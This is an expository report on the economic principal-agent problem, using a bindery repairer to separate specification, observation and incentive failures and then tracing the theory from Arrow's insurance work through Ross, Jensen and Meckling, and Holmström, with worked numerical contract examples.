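# The principal-agent problem: how delegation fails through specification, observation and incentives

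## What delegation involves and three ways it fails

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to carry out a task or make a decision, and what the agent does falls short of what the principal wanted. Patients rely on physicians in this way, shareholders rely on the managers who run their companies, and landlords rely on tenant farmers. Economists built a general theory of these relationships in the 1970s and took much of its vocabulary from insurance. The financial economist Stephen Ross (1973), in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, counted as an agent anyone who acts for or represents someone else "in a particular domain of decision problems". Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, extended the idea to cases where neither party has hired the other. In his example, a driver who causes a collision is the agent and the person hit is the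 principal, because the driver's care affects the victim's welfare and the victim cannot easily observe it.

Most of the theory, though, concerns people who hire each other. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, attribute delegation to the gains from dividing up work and to the principal's lack of time or skill. Those same reasons tend to leave the principal poorly informed. Someone who hires an expert for knowledge she lacks is badly placed to check how the expert uses it, and the agent may learn things on the job, such as how hard the task is or what it really costs, that she never finds out. She relies instead on a contract, which specifies in advance what the agent should do and ties pay or punishment to something both sides can later establish.

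### One machine, three losses

Take the owner of a small bindery who hires a repairer to keep her folding machine running.

A specification failure occurs when the instructions, contract or performance measure (the observed quantity on which pay depends) omit or misstate something the principal cares about. Suppose the repairer is entirely willing, but nobody tells him that the machine stands against the wall of a room the owner rents to a music teacher. When the cooling fan wears out, he fits a cheaper, louder one. The machine runs perfectly, but the teacher moves out because of the noise. This counts as a specification failure because a fuller instruction, in this case one sentence about the teacher, would have prevented the loss. Watching the repairer work would not have revealed the problem, because he did the job conscientiously and well.

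More goodwill from the repairer would not have helped either, if "identical interests" means only that he wants the owner to get what she wants. If it also meant that he knew all her preferences and every fact relevant to them, nobody would ever need instructions. The test therefore has to hold the agent's knowledge fixed, and this repairer doesn't know that the owner wants quiet.

Owners leave things out because they forget them or cannot foresee them. Cost is another reason. Arrow concludes that the costs of stating a complicated contract, understanding it, and verifying which of its terms apply create a steady pressure towards simple ones.

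Now suppose the owner's instructions are complete. They include greasing the bearings inside a sealed housing, which is slow and dirty work, and the repairer skips it. The owner cannot see into the housing. She sees only whether the machine runs, and machines sometimes break down after good servicing and keep running after bad. This is an observation failure, in which the principal cannot see, or cannot prove, what the agent did or knew. A perfect view of the agent would have prevented the loss, provided that the owner could act on what she saw. Chance is an important part of the problem. Arrow, like Laffont and Martimort, points out that if effort alone determined the result, the owner could infer from a breakdown that the bearings had not been greased, even without looking.

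Much of what principals can see is not verifiable, meaning that a court could not use it to enforce a contract. CORE Econ's *Getting the work done*, a textbook unit on employment, gives the example of a restaurant owner who wants her waiters to be pleasant. She can watch a waiter fail to smile all evening, but it is hard to imagine a court deciding whether he smiled too little to earn his wages.

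In the last variation, the repairer earns a margin on the parts he sells. He tells the owner that the motor is worn out, fits a new one in front of her, and bills her for it, although the old one had years left. An incentive failure occurs when the agent gains by acting differently from how the principal would wish. The test is whether the loss would have been avoided if the two had identical interests. A repairer who earned no margin and had some regard for the owner's money would have left the motor alone. The owner saw exactly what he did but could not judge whether it was needed.

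*Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers* (Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, 2016) reports a field experiment that varied whether computer repair shops knew that an insurer would pay. Repair costs were 80% higher when the shop knew, according to the University of Cologne's *Expensive services for insured customers*. Most of the difference came from unneeded parts and overcharged working time. When the researchers surveyed repair shops, the main explanation was that insured customers worry less about the bill. A shop gains from a needless part whoever pays for it, so insurance presumably changed how closely anyone would check the work and the bill.

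### How the failures depend on one another

Applying all three tests to all three cases gives the following.

| Loss | Fuller instruction | Perfect view, with proof | Identical interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud fan, willing repairer | prevents it | no help | no help |
| Skipped greasing | no help | prevents it | prevents it |
| Needless motor | no help | prevents it | prevents it |

The last two rows are the same because the skipped greasing and the needless motor each require both of the ingredients that Laffont and Martimort name, conflicting objectives and information that the principal lacks. Removing either ingredient removes the problem, which is the main claim of incentive theory. The separate labels are still useful because the two failures have different remedies. No contract can make greasing pleasant, so the owner does better to find a way to check it. The margin on parts is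 a term of the deal, so she can pay a flat fee instead.

Unseen effort, then, does no harm by itself. The owner can leave the repairer alone with the sealed housing if he cares about the machine as she does and knows what she wants done to it. If he doesn't share her concern, pay can sometimes align their interests. Ross showed that, for a limited class of preferences, paying the agent a fixed sum plus a share of the payoff gives both parties the same attitude to risk, so the agent picks the act the principal would have picked. But Ross's model assumes that the act takes no effort. Greasing the machine does, and a share of the owner's profits only partly makes up for it.

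Diverging interests do little harm when the principal can fully specify the agent's conduct, observe it and enforce it. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' scientific background to that year's economics prize for Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström, explains how. The principal ties pay directly to the action and widens the gap between pay for the right action and pay for any other until the agent prefers the right one. Even a lazy and greedy repairer would then grease the bearings. The Academy calls the assumption behind this very strong and adds that the penalty for a wrong action may have to be large. A repairer with no savings cannot pay a large penalty, so diverging interests can still do some harm.

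Specification failure differs from the other two because it can do harm even when the parties have the same goals. Economists have studied such parties in team theory. Radner (2018), who helped to develop it, defines a team as decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different things and may act on different information. The difficulty is getting the right facts to the right person, as with the repairer who never heard about the music teacher. Theodore Groves, who extended team theory to members with their own aims, remarked that the standard team problem has no incentive problem because it involves no conflict of interest.

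Laffont and Martimort would not count a loss of this kind as a principal-agent problem, since they treat conflict as a necessary ingredient. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that competing incentives are neither necessary nor sufficient, because an agent who shares the principal's incentives may still act against her wishes for lack of information. The two sides agree that competing incentives are not sufficient, and their dispute over necessity is mostly about where to draw the boundary of the subject. The wider boundary has some merit. Hendry (2002), in *The principal's other problems*, assumed honest and dutiful agents and arrived, with one exception, at essentially the same predictions as standard agency theory. If that is right, effects that people usually attribute to self-interest may come from delegation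 itself, and the mere presence of bonuses and inspections in a firm is weak evidence that its employees are selfish.

### The economists' own headings

This report sorts the literature by failures of specification, observation and incentives, but economists more often sort it by what the principal doesn't know. Arrow distinguished hidden action, where the agent makes a choice the principal cannot observe, from hidden information, where the agent has observed something the principal has not. The older names are moral hazard and adverse selection, though Arrow thought these terms strictly fitted only special cases. The skipped greasing is an example of hidden action, and the needless motor is an example of hidden information. Both categories combine an observation failure with an incentive failure, and models of them nearly always take it for granted that the principal's and agent's interests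 diverge.

A third heading, incomplete contracts, is the closest to specification failure. An incomplete contract leaves some relevant circumstances without an enforceable instruction, and part of the theory concerns who should decide when one of them arises. The match is loose, partly because these models, too, mostly assume that each side will use a gap for its own benefit, so the willing repairer hardly appears in them. In addition, a contract may omit the noise because nobody thought of it or because no court could measure it, and only the first is purely a matter of specification. The Academy mentions that an action may be unobservable, hard to describe in advance, or impossible for a court to verify, but in its account the classic model treats all three cases alike: pay cannot depend on the action, so it must depend on some imperfect measure of it. This simplification is reasonable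 in a model, but it hides the fact that the remedies differ.

LaCroix, writing about artificial intelligence, uses yet another classification, by objectives, information and principals. The first two roughly match specification and observation. LaCroix has no separate category for diverging incentives, because he holds that an artificial agent has no values except the objectives people program into it, so any conflict must come from a misstated objective. The third category, principals, concerns whose wishes count when developers, users and bystanders disagree. The bindery has one owner, and most models of the 1970s likewise have one principal whose wishes are settled.

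### Terms and notation

The agent's effort, *e*, includes care and diligence as well as exertion, and costs the agent *c(e)*. The result, *x*, depends partly on *e* and partly on luck. Pay is *s(x)*, a rule the parties fix before the work starts, and the principal keeps *x* − *s(x)*. Incentive strength, alpha, is the amount by which pay changes for each unit of *x*. An alpha of zero is a flat wage, and with an alpha of one the agent bears every gain and loss.

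Because outcomes depend partly on luck, each party can choose only the probabilities of different outcomes. The theory assumes that each maximises expected utility, meaning that each scores every possible outcome, weights the scores by their probabilities and picks the option with the highest total. A risk-averse person prefers a certain 400 to an even chance of 300 or 500, although both average 400. Economists usually assume that the agent is risk-averse and the principal is not, because the principal is often richer or has her money spread more widely.

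This example uses invented numbers to show how the remaining terms fit together. The folding machine is worth 1,000 to the owner in a month when it runs and nothing in a month when it breaks down. It runs in eight months out of ten with careful servicing and in two out of ten without it. Careful servicing costs the repairer 120, and he could earn 300 elsewhere.

If the owner could see whether the repairer took care, and could prove it when he didn't, she would pay him 420 for a carefully serviced machine and nothing otherwise. She would gain an average of 600 a month from care that costs 120, and the repairer would carry no risk. This is the first best, the outcome the parties could reach if the agent's action and information were observable and a contract could depend on them.

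The owner can't see whether he takes care, so under a flat payment of 420 he could skip the work and keep the 120 meant to cover his effort. The contract must therefore meet two conditions. The incentive constraint requires that, given the pay, he prefers the action she wants. Care raises the chance of a good month by 0.6, so the bonus for a good month must be at least 200 to cover his effort (0.6 × 200 = 120). The participation constraint requires that he expects to do at least as well as he would elsewhere. If he takes care, a bonus of 200 is worth 160 to him on average, so adding fixed pay of 260 brings his expected pay to 420, which covers his effort and the 300 he gave up. If he did not mind risk, this contract would be enough, and the owner would pay no more on average than before.

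But his pay now varies by 200 depending on something he only partly controls. In the Academy's simple model, the cost of this risk is half of *r* times the variance of his pay, where *r* measures how much he dislikes risk. The variance is 6,400 whether the odds are two in ten or eight in ten, so the bonus need not change. If *r* is 0.005, the risk costs 16, so the fixed part of his pay rises to 276 and care costs the owner 136 instead of 120. This is the second best, the best outcome attainable when the agent must have a reason to act as wanted. Sometimes the second best is to forgo care. If a running month were worth only 220, care would bring in 132 on average, which is more than 120 but less than 136, so the owner would do better to pay a flat 300 and accept the breakdowns.

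In this contract alpha is 0.2, so a result of 1,000 earns a bonus of 200. The result *x* is whatever the contract records, which in the bindery is whether the machine ran. The repairer therefore earns the same pay whether the fan is quiet or loud that month, at any value of alpha.

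## From insurance to a general theory of agency, 1963 to 1976

Insurers have long known that people take less care of property when someone else will pay for the damage, a tendency they call moral hazard. Arrow brought it into economic theory in 1963 with *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*. Ideally, he wrote, insurance covers events outside the policyholder's control, but few events fit that description. Carelessness makes fires more likely, even though they often start by chance. People don't choose to fall ill, but the bill depends on which doctor they pick and how much treatment they want.

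Insurance weakens the reason to prevent a loss, as an invented example shows. A shopkeeper would lose 100,000 in a fire. The chance of one is 5% a year, or 2% if she spends 1,000 a year on precautions, so the precautions save 3,000 a year on average. With full cover, though, she pays for them and the insurer keeps the saving. If the insurer can't check whether she takes them, she won't, and the insurer must charge at least 5,000 a year. If she could prove that she took them, she would pay 3,000 in all, 2,000 for the policy and 1,000 for the precautions. One remedy is to leave part of the loss with her. If she bore a third of it, precautions would save her 1,000 a year on average, which just covers their cost. A smaller share would be enough if she dislikes large losses.

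Many medical policies already left patients to pay part of each bill, and Arrow gave moral hazard as one reason. He proved that a buyer whose premium exceeds her average claim does best with full cover above a fixed deductible, and that an insurer who also dislikes risk should split each extra unit of loss with her. Both proofs assume that luck alone determines the size of the loss, so moral hazard plays no part in them. Arrow did not think that moral hazard changed the case for much wider insurance.

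Pauly (1968), in *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, replied that some medical expenses may be better left uninsured. A patient with full cover uses care as though it were free, even though everyone's premiums pay for it. Suppose 100 people share a policy, and each could make an extra visit to the doctor that costs 50 and is worth 20 to the patient. Anyone who goes adds only 0.50 to his own premium, so he gains 19.50. If all 100 go, each pays 50 more for something worth 20. They would all be better off if nobody went, but no one gains by holding back alone.

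Pauly insisted that this was ordinary rational behaviour and not "moral perfidy". In his published reply, Arrow conceded that complete insurance is no longer the best arrangement when it changes how much care people want. *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, a retrospective from Penn LDI at the University of Pennsylvania, quotes both.

An insurer who knew which visits were worth 50 could refuse to pay for the others. Arrow had pointed out that physicians do some of this screening for insurers when they certify that a treatment is necessary. He called this check far from perfect, since a physician may prescribe a more expensive drug or a private nurse because it is convenient or pleases the patient.

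Spence and Zeckhauser (1971), in *Insurance, Information, and Individual Action*, showed how the best insurance policy depends on what the insurer can observe. In their model, the insurer breaks even and designs the policy to make a typical customer as well off as possible. The customer may act before a chance event, for example by fireproofing a house, or after it, for example by buying treatment for an illness.

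| When the customer acts | What the insurer sees | Best available policy |
|---|---|---|
| Never | The chance event | Spreads all the risk |
| Before chance | The action and the result | Spreads all the risk and secures the right action |
| Before chance | Only the result | Spreads some of the risk and weakens the reason for care |
| After chance | The chance event, such as the illness | Spreads all the risk and leaves spending undistorted |
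| After chance | Only the action, such as the spending | Spreads some of the risk and encourages overspending |

An insurer who sees the customer's action can induce the right one by making the payout poor enough after any other. If the insurer sees only the result, protection can't be complete, because customers must be better off after a good result than after a bad one or nobody would pay for precautions. In health insurance, a payment based on the diagnosis works well because the patient then pays the full price of each additional treatment. Spence and Zeckhauser found that an insurer who can see the illness gains nothing by also seeing the bills.

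They illustrated the last row of the table with sleep. Suppose an insurer can observe only how many hours a person sleeps, and that this reveals perfectly how ill he is. If the insurer pays more to people who sleep more, everyone has a reason to sleep too long. Sleep might still reveal exactly how ill each person is, but the payment has distorted how long people sleep. So paying people according to a measure they control can do harm even when the measure is perfectly informative.

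### A fee that depends on the result

In 1973 Ross set out the same structure without the insurance setting. An agent chooses an act, and the act and chance together determine a payoff *x*, from which the agent receives a fee *s(x)*.

The fee depends on the payoff alone. Ross acknowledged that a principal could pay for the act itself, but the problem then loses most of its interest, because she can force the act she wants, as Spence and Zeckhauser's insurer does. Ross assumed that the principal knows exactly how the agent will respond to any fee. Even so, she can't just tell him what to do, because she would have to check that he did it, and Ross thought that monitoring, even where it was feasible, would cost too much to be practical.

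He then asked when a fee would make the agent choose as the principal would. Write *U* for the principal's utility and *G* for the agent's. Ross borrowed a condition from Robert Wilson's work on syndicates, which he called similarity:

*U*(*x* − *s(x)*) = *a* · *G*(*s(x)*) + *b*, for every payoff *x*, with *a* greater than zero.

When their utilities fit this equation, the principal's utility is the agent's utility on a different scale, much as Fahrenheit and Celsius are different scales for temperature. The two people therefore agree on which risky act is better, so the agent can follow his own preferences and nobody needs to watch him.

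For example, suppose that each person's utility from an amount *y* is −exp(−*y*/*T*), where *T* measures tolerance for risk. The principal's *T* is 300 and the agent's is 100. A safe act yields 200 for certain, while a risky act yields 0 or 1,000 with equal chances. If the agent gets a quarter of the payoff, both value the risky act as much as a certain total payoff of about 246, so both prefer it to the safe act. If he gets half, he values the risky act at only about 137 and chooses the safe one. The principal, who now bears less of the risk, values the risky act at about 312 and would prefer it. The larger share makes the agent less useful to her because he tolerates less risk than she does. Adding a fixed sum to his fee would not change these comparisons.

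Similarity is not hard to achieve by itself, since for most pairs of people some fee schedule satisfies the equation. The trouble is that the schedule may share risk badly. Risk sharing is efficient when no shift of money between good and bad outcomes would help both people, which requires

*U′*(*x* − *s*) = *λ* · *G′*(*s*),

where *U′* and *G′* are the satisfaction each gets from a little more money and *λ* is a constant. Asking for both conditions at once leaves very little freedom. If the payoff rises slightly and the fee rises by a fraction *s′* of the increase, similarity requires that *U′* · (1 − *s′*) = *a* · *G′* · *s′*. Replacing *U′* with *λ* · *G′* and cancelling *G′* gives

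*s′* = *λ* / (*a* + *λ*),

which is the same at every payoff. The fee must therefore be a straight line, a fixed sum plus a constant share. Ross showed that any two of similarity, efficient sharing and a straight-line fee imply the third.

A linear fee shares risk efficiently only if the principal's and agent's tolerances for risk change at the same constant rate as each grows richer. The tolerances of 300 and 100 qualify because neither changes with wealth. If the principal's tolerance rose sharply with wealth and the agent's didn't, efficient sharing would leave her with a growing share of the risk at high payoffs, so the fee could not be linear. Ross called the class of preferences that meet this condition important but very limited.

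Ross also found tasks for which preferences don't matter. If one act gives a better result than every other in all circumstances, timid and bold agents will both choose it. The same is true of many estimation problems, in which the agent guesses an unknown quantity and the payoff depends on the size of his error. Ross concluded that the need to motivate agents often does not conflict with efficiency.

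That conclusion doesn't cover agents who would rather do less work, and Harris and Raviv (1979) observed that most agency relationships involve such agents. For other cases, Ross derived a condition that adds a term for motivation to the rule for efficient sharing. Economists didn't work out the general solution for hidden effort until the early 1980s.

### What control costs, and what the principal wants

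Mitnick (2006), in *Origin of the Theory of Agency*, recalls reaching a theory of agency by a different route. He was a doctoral student in political science at the University of Pennsylvania, where Ross taught economics. In 1965 the economist Armen Alchian had remarked that owners must pay to detect and police what their managers do, and that they should forgo policing that costs more than the profit it would save. Mitnick thought the same was true of every principal, who bears costs in specifying what the agent should do, observing him and policing him.

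The bindery owner could write down every preference she has about her building, look inside the sealed housing each week, and take the repairer to court over each lapse. Each measure would prevent some losses, but past a certain point would cost more than it saved. Mitnick concluded that agents never behave exactly as the principal wishes, because perfecting their behaviour would cost more than it is worth. Institutions then develop around these imperfections. One is the fiduciary norm, the expectation that people such as lawyers and trustees will put their clients first, which reduces what clients spend on watching them.

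"Never" is too strong, since Ross's special cases include agents who do what the principal wants without supervision. The argument is also hard to refute unless someone measures the costs, because any failure might be one that wasn't worth fixing. Still, it shows that an unpunished lapse is poor evidence of bad management.

Mitnick went to see Ross in about June 1973, and they talked briefly about the difficulty of modelling what it means to act for someone. As Mitnick remembers it, Ross called one part of this the "ice cream cone problem". The agent must choose what the principal wants without knowing her preferences, like someone sent to buy an ice cream for a friend who never mentioned a flavour. Ross considered the problem essentially insoluble without more information about the friend's tastes. Mitnick thought people solve it all the time by relying on norms and on what they can learn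 from others.

This is the position of the willing repairer who fits the loud fan. Ross's published model avoids it because his principal wants only money and the agent knows this. Arrow's 1963 article contains a good example of the kind of solution Mitnick had in mind. A patient has to leave many decisions to the physician, and the physician's safest course is to give whatever treatment the profession currently considers best. Following that norm settles which treatment to give, but not necessarily as the patient would have chosen. Arrow noted that a physician who compromises on quality, even to save the patient money, risks looking like a disloyal agent. A patient who would have preferred the cheaper treatment may therefore get the expensive one from a conscientious doctor.

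There is some dispute over who founded the theory. Mitnick credits Ross with the economic theory of agency and himself with an institutional one, and objects when scholars name Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) as the origin of both. The dates support his objection. Ross delivered his paper in December 1972 and published it in May 1973. Mitnick presented his at a political science conference later that year and published a journal article in 1975, although political scientists took little notice of the theory until the mid-1980s. Jensen and Meckling cite Ross, among others, as part of "a growing literature".

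The evidence that Ross and Mitnick worked independently is weaker. Mitnick says that he began writing in the autumn of 1972 and did not see Ross's paper until it was in print, when he added a summary and critique of it to his own. His history is a participant's account, and he plainly feels that others have cited him too little. He quotes a 2005 review by the sociologist Susan Shapiro, who also judged that the two theories emerged "apparently independently". Much of the substance of both theories was older. Ross took the idea of similarity from Wilson, and Arrow had already compared the physician to an agent. By Mitnick's own reckoning, he and Ross added the proposal that all these relationships belong under one general theory.

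### Agency costs

Earlier work had mostly asked how a principal should design a contract. Jensen and Meckling instead assumed that people already write the best contracts they can, and asked what the remaining conflict costs and who pays for it. They defined agency costs as the sum of the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on "bonding" (assurances of good conduct, such as paying for an independent audit), and the "residual loss" left after both. They counted budget limits, pay policies and operating rules as monitoring, as well as observation.

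Their main case is a founder who runs a company and sells some of its shares. She enjoys perks at the company's expense, such as thick carpets, a bigger computer than the business needs, or supplies bought from her friends. Suppose the firm would be worth 2,000 (in thousands of dollars) without perks. Perks that cost *F* reduce its value by *F* and are worth 20√*F* to her.

While she owns all the shares, she adds perks until one more unit of spending brings her exactly one unit of benefit. The marginal benefit is 10/√*F*, so she stops at *F* = 100, where the perks are worth 200 to her and cost 100. Once she has sold half the shares, each unit of perks costs her only half a unit, so she continues until 10/√*F* = 1/2, which gives *F* = 400. The perks are now worth 400 and cost 400, so the earlier surplus of 100 is gone. She still gains by taking them, because her remaining shares lose only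 200.

The share she keeps is her incentive strength, alpha, and the surplus lost in this example is 100 × (1/alpha − 1)². The loss is small when she sells a small stake, but it grows quickly as she sells more. If she keeps 95 percent, like the manager in Jensen and Meckling's illustration, the loss is less than 0.3. If she sells three quarters of the firm, it is 900.

Who bears the loss depends on what the buyers expect. As sole owner, the founder has a firm worth 1,900 and perks worth 200, for a total of 2,100. If the buyers assume that she will keep her perks at 200, they pay 950 for half the firm. She then has 950 in cash, shares worth 800 and perks worth 400, for a total of 2,150. She has gained 50, and the buyers have lost 150 because their half is also worth only 800.

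Jensen and Meckling assume that buyers anticipate this. They know the firm will be worth 1,600 after the sale, so they pay 800 for half. The founder ends up with 800 in cash, 800 in shares and 400 in perks, for a total of 2,000. The buyers break even and she bears the entire loss of 100. She might sincerely promise to keep her perks at 100, but the buyers know that once she has their money she will prefer 400.

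She therefore has good reason to want someone to restrain her. Suppose a strict audit costing 40 would limit perks to 100, and a looser one costing 10 would limit them to 225.

| Arrangement | Perks, *F* | Worth of perks to founder | Value of firm after perks and audit | Founder's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole owner | 100 | 200 | 1,900 | 2,100 |
| Half sold, no audit | 400 | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
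| Half sold, strict audit | 100 | 200 | 1,860 | 2,060 |
| Half sold, looser audit | 225 | 300 | 1,765 | 2,065 |

The founder does better with either audit than with none, so she would offer the buyers the right to inspect her books. It makes no difference who pays the auditor, because the buyers subtract any cost they bear from the price of the shares. The looser audit is better because it costs 10 and leaves a residual loss of 25, for an agency cost of 35, whereas the strict audit costs 40 and leaves no residual loss. This illustrates Mitnick's point that perfect control may not be worth its cost.

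The fall in the firm's market value exceeds the harm. Without an audit the value drops by 300, from 1,900 to 1,600, but the founder's extra perks are worth 200 to her, so her own loss is 100. Jensen and Meckling call the 300 the gross agency cost and the 100 the net agency cost. She will accept the net cost if the cash is worth enough to her, for instance because it pays for a profitable project she could not finance alone.

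Jensen and Meckling thought that a manager with a smaller stake probably does less damage by taking perks than by losing interest in finding new ventures, which demand effort and bring anxiety. An auditor can check for perks such as office carpets much more easily than for ventures that nobody looked for, so monitoring may work least well against the more serious problem.

They also argued that such losses are inefficient only when compared with a world in which ensuring obedience costs nothing. If buyers foresee the losses, the founder pays for them and so has every reason to keep them as small as she can. The argument still holds if individual buyers misjudge individual founders, provided that the errors are independent and average out across many firms. But if buyers in general are too trusting, they bear part of the cost and the founder has less reason to reduce it. The model also has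 only one round of investment and financing, so she never returns to the market with a reputation to protect.

The argument also does not extend to markets as a whole. Arnott and Stiglitz showed that a competitive market with moral hazard is inefficient, except in certain limiting cases, even after allowing for what insurers cannot observe.

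## Paying for results when effort cannot be seen, 1974 to 1983

Jensen and Meckling assumed that people write the best contracts they can. In the same years, other economists were working out what the best contract is when agents dislike effort and the principal can't see how hard they work. James Mirrlees gave the problem its standard form in papers that circulated from 1974. Holmström (1979) built on those papers in *Moral hazard and observability* to work out what pay should depend on.

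The principal picks the effort *e* that she would like and a pay rule *s(x)* that will bring it about. Let *u* be the agent's utility from money, *R* the utility he could get elsewhere, and E[ · | *e*] the average over good and bad luck when his effort is *e*. A principal who doesn't mind risk then solves this problem:

maximise E[*x* − *s(x)* | *e*], subject to

E[*u*(*s(x)*) | *e*] − *c(e)* ≥ *R*, and

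E[*u*(*s(x)*) | *e*] − *c(e)* ≥ E[*u*(*s(x)*) | *e′*] − *c(e′)* for every other effort *e′*.

The condition involving *R* is the participation constraint. The last line is the incentive constraint, which stands for one comparison for each alternative effort the agent might choose. Without this constraint, the principal would pay a flat wage and carry all the risk herself, which is the first best.

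### When hidden effort costs nothing

Sometimes the principal can reach the first best without watching the agent. If luck plays no part, the result reveals the effort, so she can pay a flat wage for any result that meets her standard and nothing for a worse one. She can also reach the first best if luck matters but she can observe it. Harris and Raviv (1979), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information*, showed that she can then set a separate standard for each circumstance, such as one for months with power cuts and one for months without. The agent gains or loses the whole difference between his result and the standard, and watching him as well would add nothing.

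Hidden effort is also harmless if the agent doesn't mind risk and can afford the losses. The bindery owner could rent her folding machine to the repairer for 380 a month and let him keep what it earns. With careful servicing, he would take in 800 a month on average. After the rent and 120 worth of effort, he would have 300 left, which is what he could earn elsewhere. Without care, he would lose 180 a month on average. The owner gets 380 whatever happens, the same as her average gain in the first best.

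But in a bad month the repairer has to pay the 380 out of his own pocket. The earlier contract of 260 plus a bonus of 200 avoids this, but only because the owner has to match what he could earn elsewhere. Suppose he could earn nothing elsewhere and has no savings. The bonus must still be 200 to make care worthwhile, so even with no base pay he expects to earn 160 for effort that costs him 120. The owner would like to recover the extra 40 by charging him for the job, but he couldn't pay it in a bad month, so he keeps it.

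Finally, some results prove that the agent shirked. Suppose output equals effort plus a random amount between 0 and 1, with all amounts equally likely. An agent who supplies an effort of 2 always produces at least 2, so an output of 1.9 proves that he supplied less. The principal can pay a flat wage for an output of 2 or more and impose a penalty for anything less. The penalty has to be heavy, because an agent who slacks only a little will probably escape it. But an agent who supplies an effort of 2 never pays it, so he bears no risk.

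Harris and Raviv found that watching the agent could help whenever he is risk-averse and the principal can't observe luck. Their conclusions don't allow for this case because they considered only pay that changes smoothly with the result, and this pay rule has a sudden drop. Holmström credits the point to Frøystein Gjesdal.

A forcing contract, such as the bindery owner's first-best offer of 420 for careful servicing, pays an agreed amount for the required action and much less for any other. Harris and Raviv proved that no other contract does better when the principal can observe both the action and the result. The agreed amount is a flat sum unless she minds risk, in which case it should rise with the result, but by less than the full increase, only so that the two share the risk.

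They also studied an inspector whose readings of the agent's effort contain errors. In their model, a contract with two branches beats any smooth one. The agent gets his scheduled pay if the reading is acceptable and a fixed, lower sum if it isn't. They suggested that this explains why dismissal is a common penalty. Holmström objected that the model made inspection too effective. Because the errors have a maximum size, a low enough reading proves shirking, and the principal can do almost as well as if she had seen the effort herself.

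### Pay follows the evidence

When none of these escapes is available, the principal has to trade risk against effort. Earlier writers had described the result as a function of effort and luck, with luck as a separate variable. Mirrlees dropped that variable and treated the agent as choosing among probability distributions over results, where better distributions take more effort. On this view, the bindery's repairer chooses between a distribution in which the machine runs eight months in ten and one that takes less effort, in which it runs two months in ten. The job is the same, but the principal's problem now looks like that of a statistician who sees a result and asks which distribution it came from.

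To see why, suppose the agent can choose only high or low effort and the principal wants high. Let *fH(x)* and *fL(x)* be the probabilities of result *x* under high and low effort. If the principal adds one small unit to his pay for result *x*, it costs her *fH(x)* on average, because she expects him to work. It raises his expected utility by *u′* · *fH(x)*, where *u′* is the utility he gets from the extra unit. It also raises the advantage of working over slacking by *u′* · [*fH(x)* − *fL(x)*].

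Write *λ* (lambda) for what one more unit of the agent's expected utility is worth to the principal, because it helps to meet the participation constraint. Write *μ* (mu) for what one more unit of advantage to working is worth to her, because it helps to meet the incentive constraint. Under the best contract, costs and benefits balance at every result:

*fH(x)* = *λ* · *u′* · *fH(x)* + *μ* · *u′* · [*fH(x)* − *fL(x)*].

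Dividing by *u′* · *fH(x)* gives the pay rule

1/*u′*(*s(x)*) = *λ* + *μ*[1 − *fL(x)*/*fH(x)*].

The left side rises with pay, because extra money means less to a risk-averse agent the more he has. The likelihood ratio *fL*/*fH* on the right measures the evidence that effort was low. If a result is equally likely under high and low effort, the bracket is zero and *λ* alone determines his pay. He gets less than this after results that are more likely under low effort, and more after results that are more likely under high effort. Stronger evidence makes the adjustment larger. In the bindery, a breakdown is four times as likely after neglect as after care, so the bracket is −3. A month without a breakdown is a quarter as likely after neglect as after care, so the bracket is 0.75.

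This result is strange because the principal docks the agent's pay when the machine breaks down, even though she knows he serviced it properly. She knows his preferences and the contract, so she correctly predicts that he will work. But he works only because of the pay rule. If she waived the deduction whenever she trusted him, he would have no reason to work, and she would be wrong to trust him. The model therefore assumes that she can commit in advance to a deduction that serves no purpose by the time it is due.

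Under the best contract, pay can even fall as results improve. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes the general case. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose a salesman's market is equally likely to be slack or brisk, and he doesn't know which when he decides whether to work. He sells 3 or 4 machines in a slack month and 7 or 8 in a brisk one, and working makes the higher number in each pair more likely.

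| Sales | Chance if he works | Chance if he doesn't | *fL*/*fH* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| 4 | 40% | 10% | 1/4 |
| 7 | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| 8 | 40% | 10% | 1/4 |

A salesman should earn the same for 4 sales as for 8, but less for 7, because selling 7 suggests he was idle during a good month for the market. A salesman with 7 sales would then hide three. Economists often exclude such cases by assuming either that agents can destroy output, so pay must never fall as output rises, or that better results are always better evidence of effort.

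The rule's sensitivity to such details also makes it a weaker explanation of real contracts. Piece rates are common in very different trades, and Holmström concedes that similar likelihood ratios can't be the reason. This weakness later led him and Paul Milgrom to a different explanation of linear pay.

### Holmström's repairer

Holmström's own example is a machine repairer. The machine earns 1 for each unit of time it runs, so the result *x* is its running time. The repairer's effort *e* sets the average running time, and *x* follows an exponential distribution, so the machine is equally likely to fail at any moment, however long it has been running. The repairer's utility is 2√*s* − *e*², where *s* is his pay. Holmström maximises the owner's average profit plus half the repairer's utility, instead of fixing the utility the repairer could get elsewhere.

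If the owner can see effort, she pays a flat *s* and weighted welfare is

*e* − *s* + √*s* − *e*²/2.

This reaches its maximum of 3/4 when *e* = 1 and *s* = 1/4. If effort is hidden, a repairer on flat pay makes no effort, so the machine earns nothing.

With many possible levels of effort, the evidence is the rate at which the probability of *x* rises with effort, as a fraction of that probability. For the exponential distribution this is (*x* − *e*)/*e*². Here 1/*u′* equals √*s* and *λ* is the repairer's weight of 1/2, so the pay rule becomes

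√*s(x)* = 1/2 + *μ*(*x* − *e*)/*e*².

If he chooses some other effort *e′*, his expected utility is 1 + 2*μ*(*e′* − *e*)/*e*² − *e′*². This is highest at *e′* = *μ*/*e*², so he will choose the intended effort only if *μ* = *e*³. The rule is then √*s(x)* = 1/2 + *e*(*x* − *e*). Since the variance of *x* is *e*², his average pay is 1/4 + *e*⁴, and weighted welfare is

1/4 + *e* − *e*²/2 − *e*⁴.

The last term is the cost of making him bear risk. It lowers the best effort from the earlier value of 1 to 1/2, the solution to 1 − *e* − 4*e*³ = 0.

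| | Effort visible | Effort hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pay | 1/4 | (*x*/2 + 1/4)² |
| Average pay | 1/4 | 5/16 |
| Owner's average profit | 3/4 | 3/16 |
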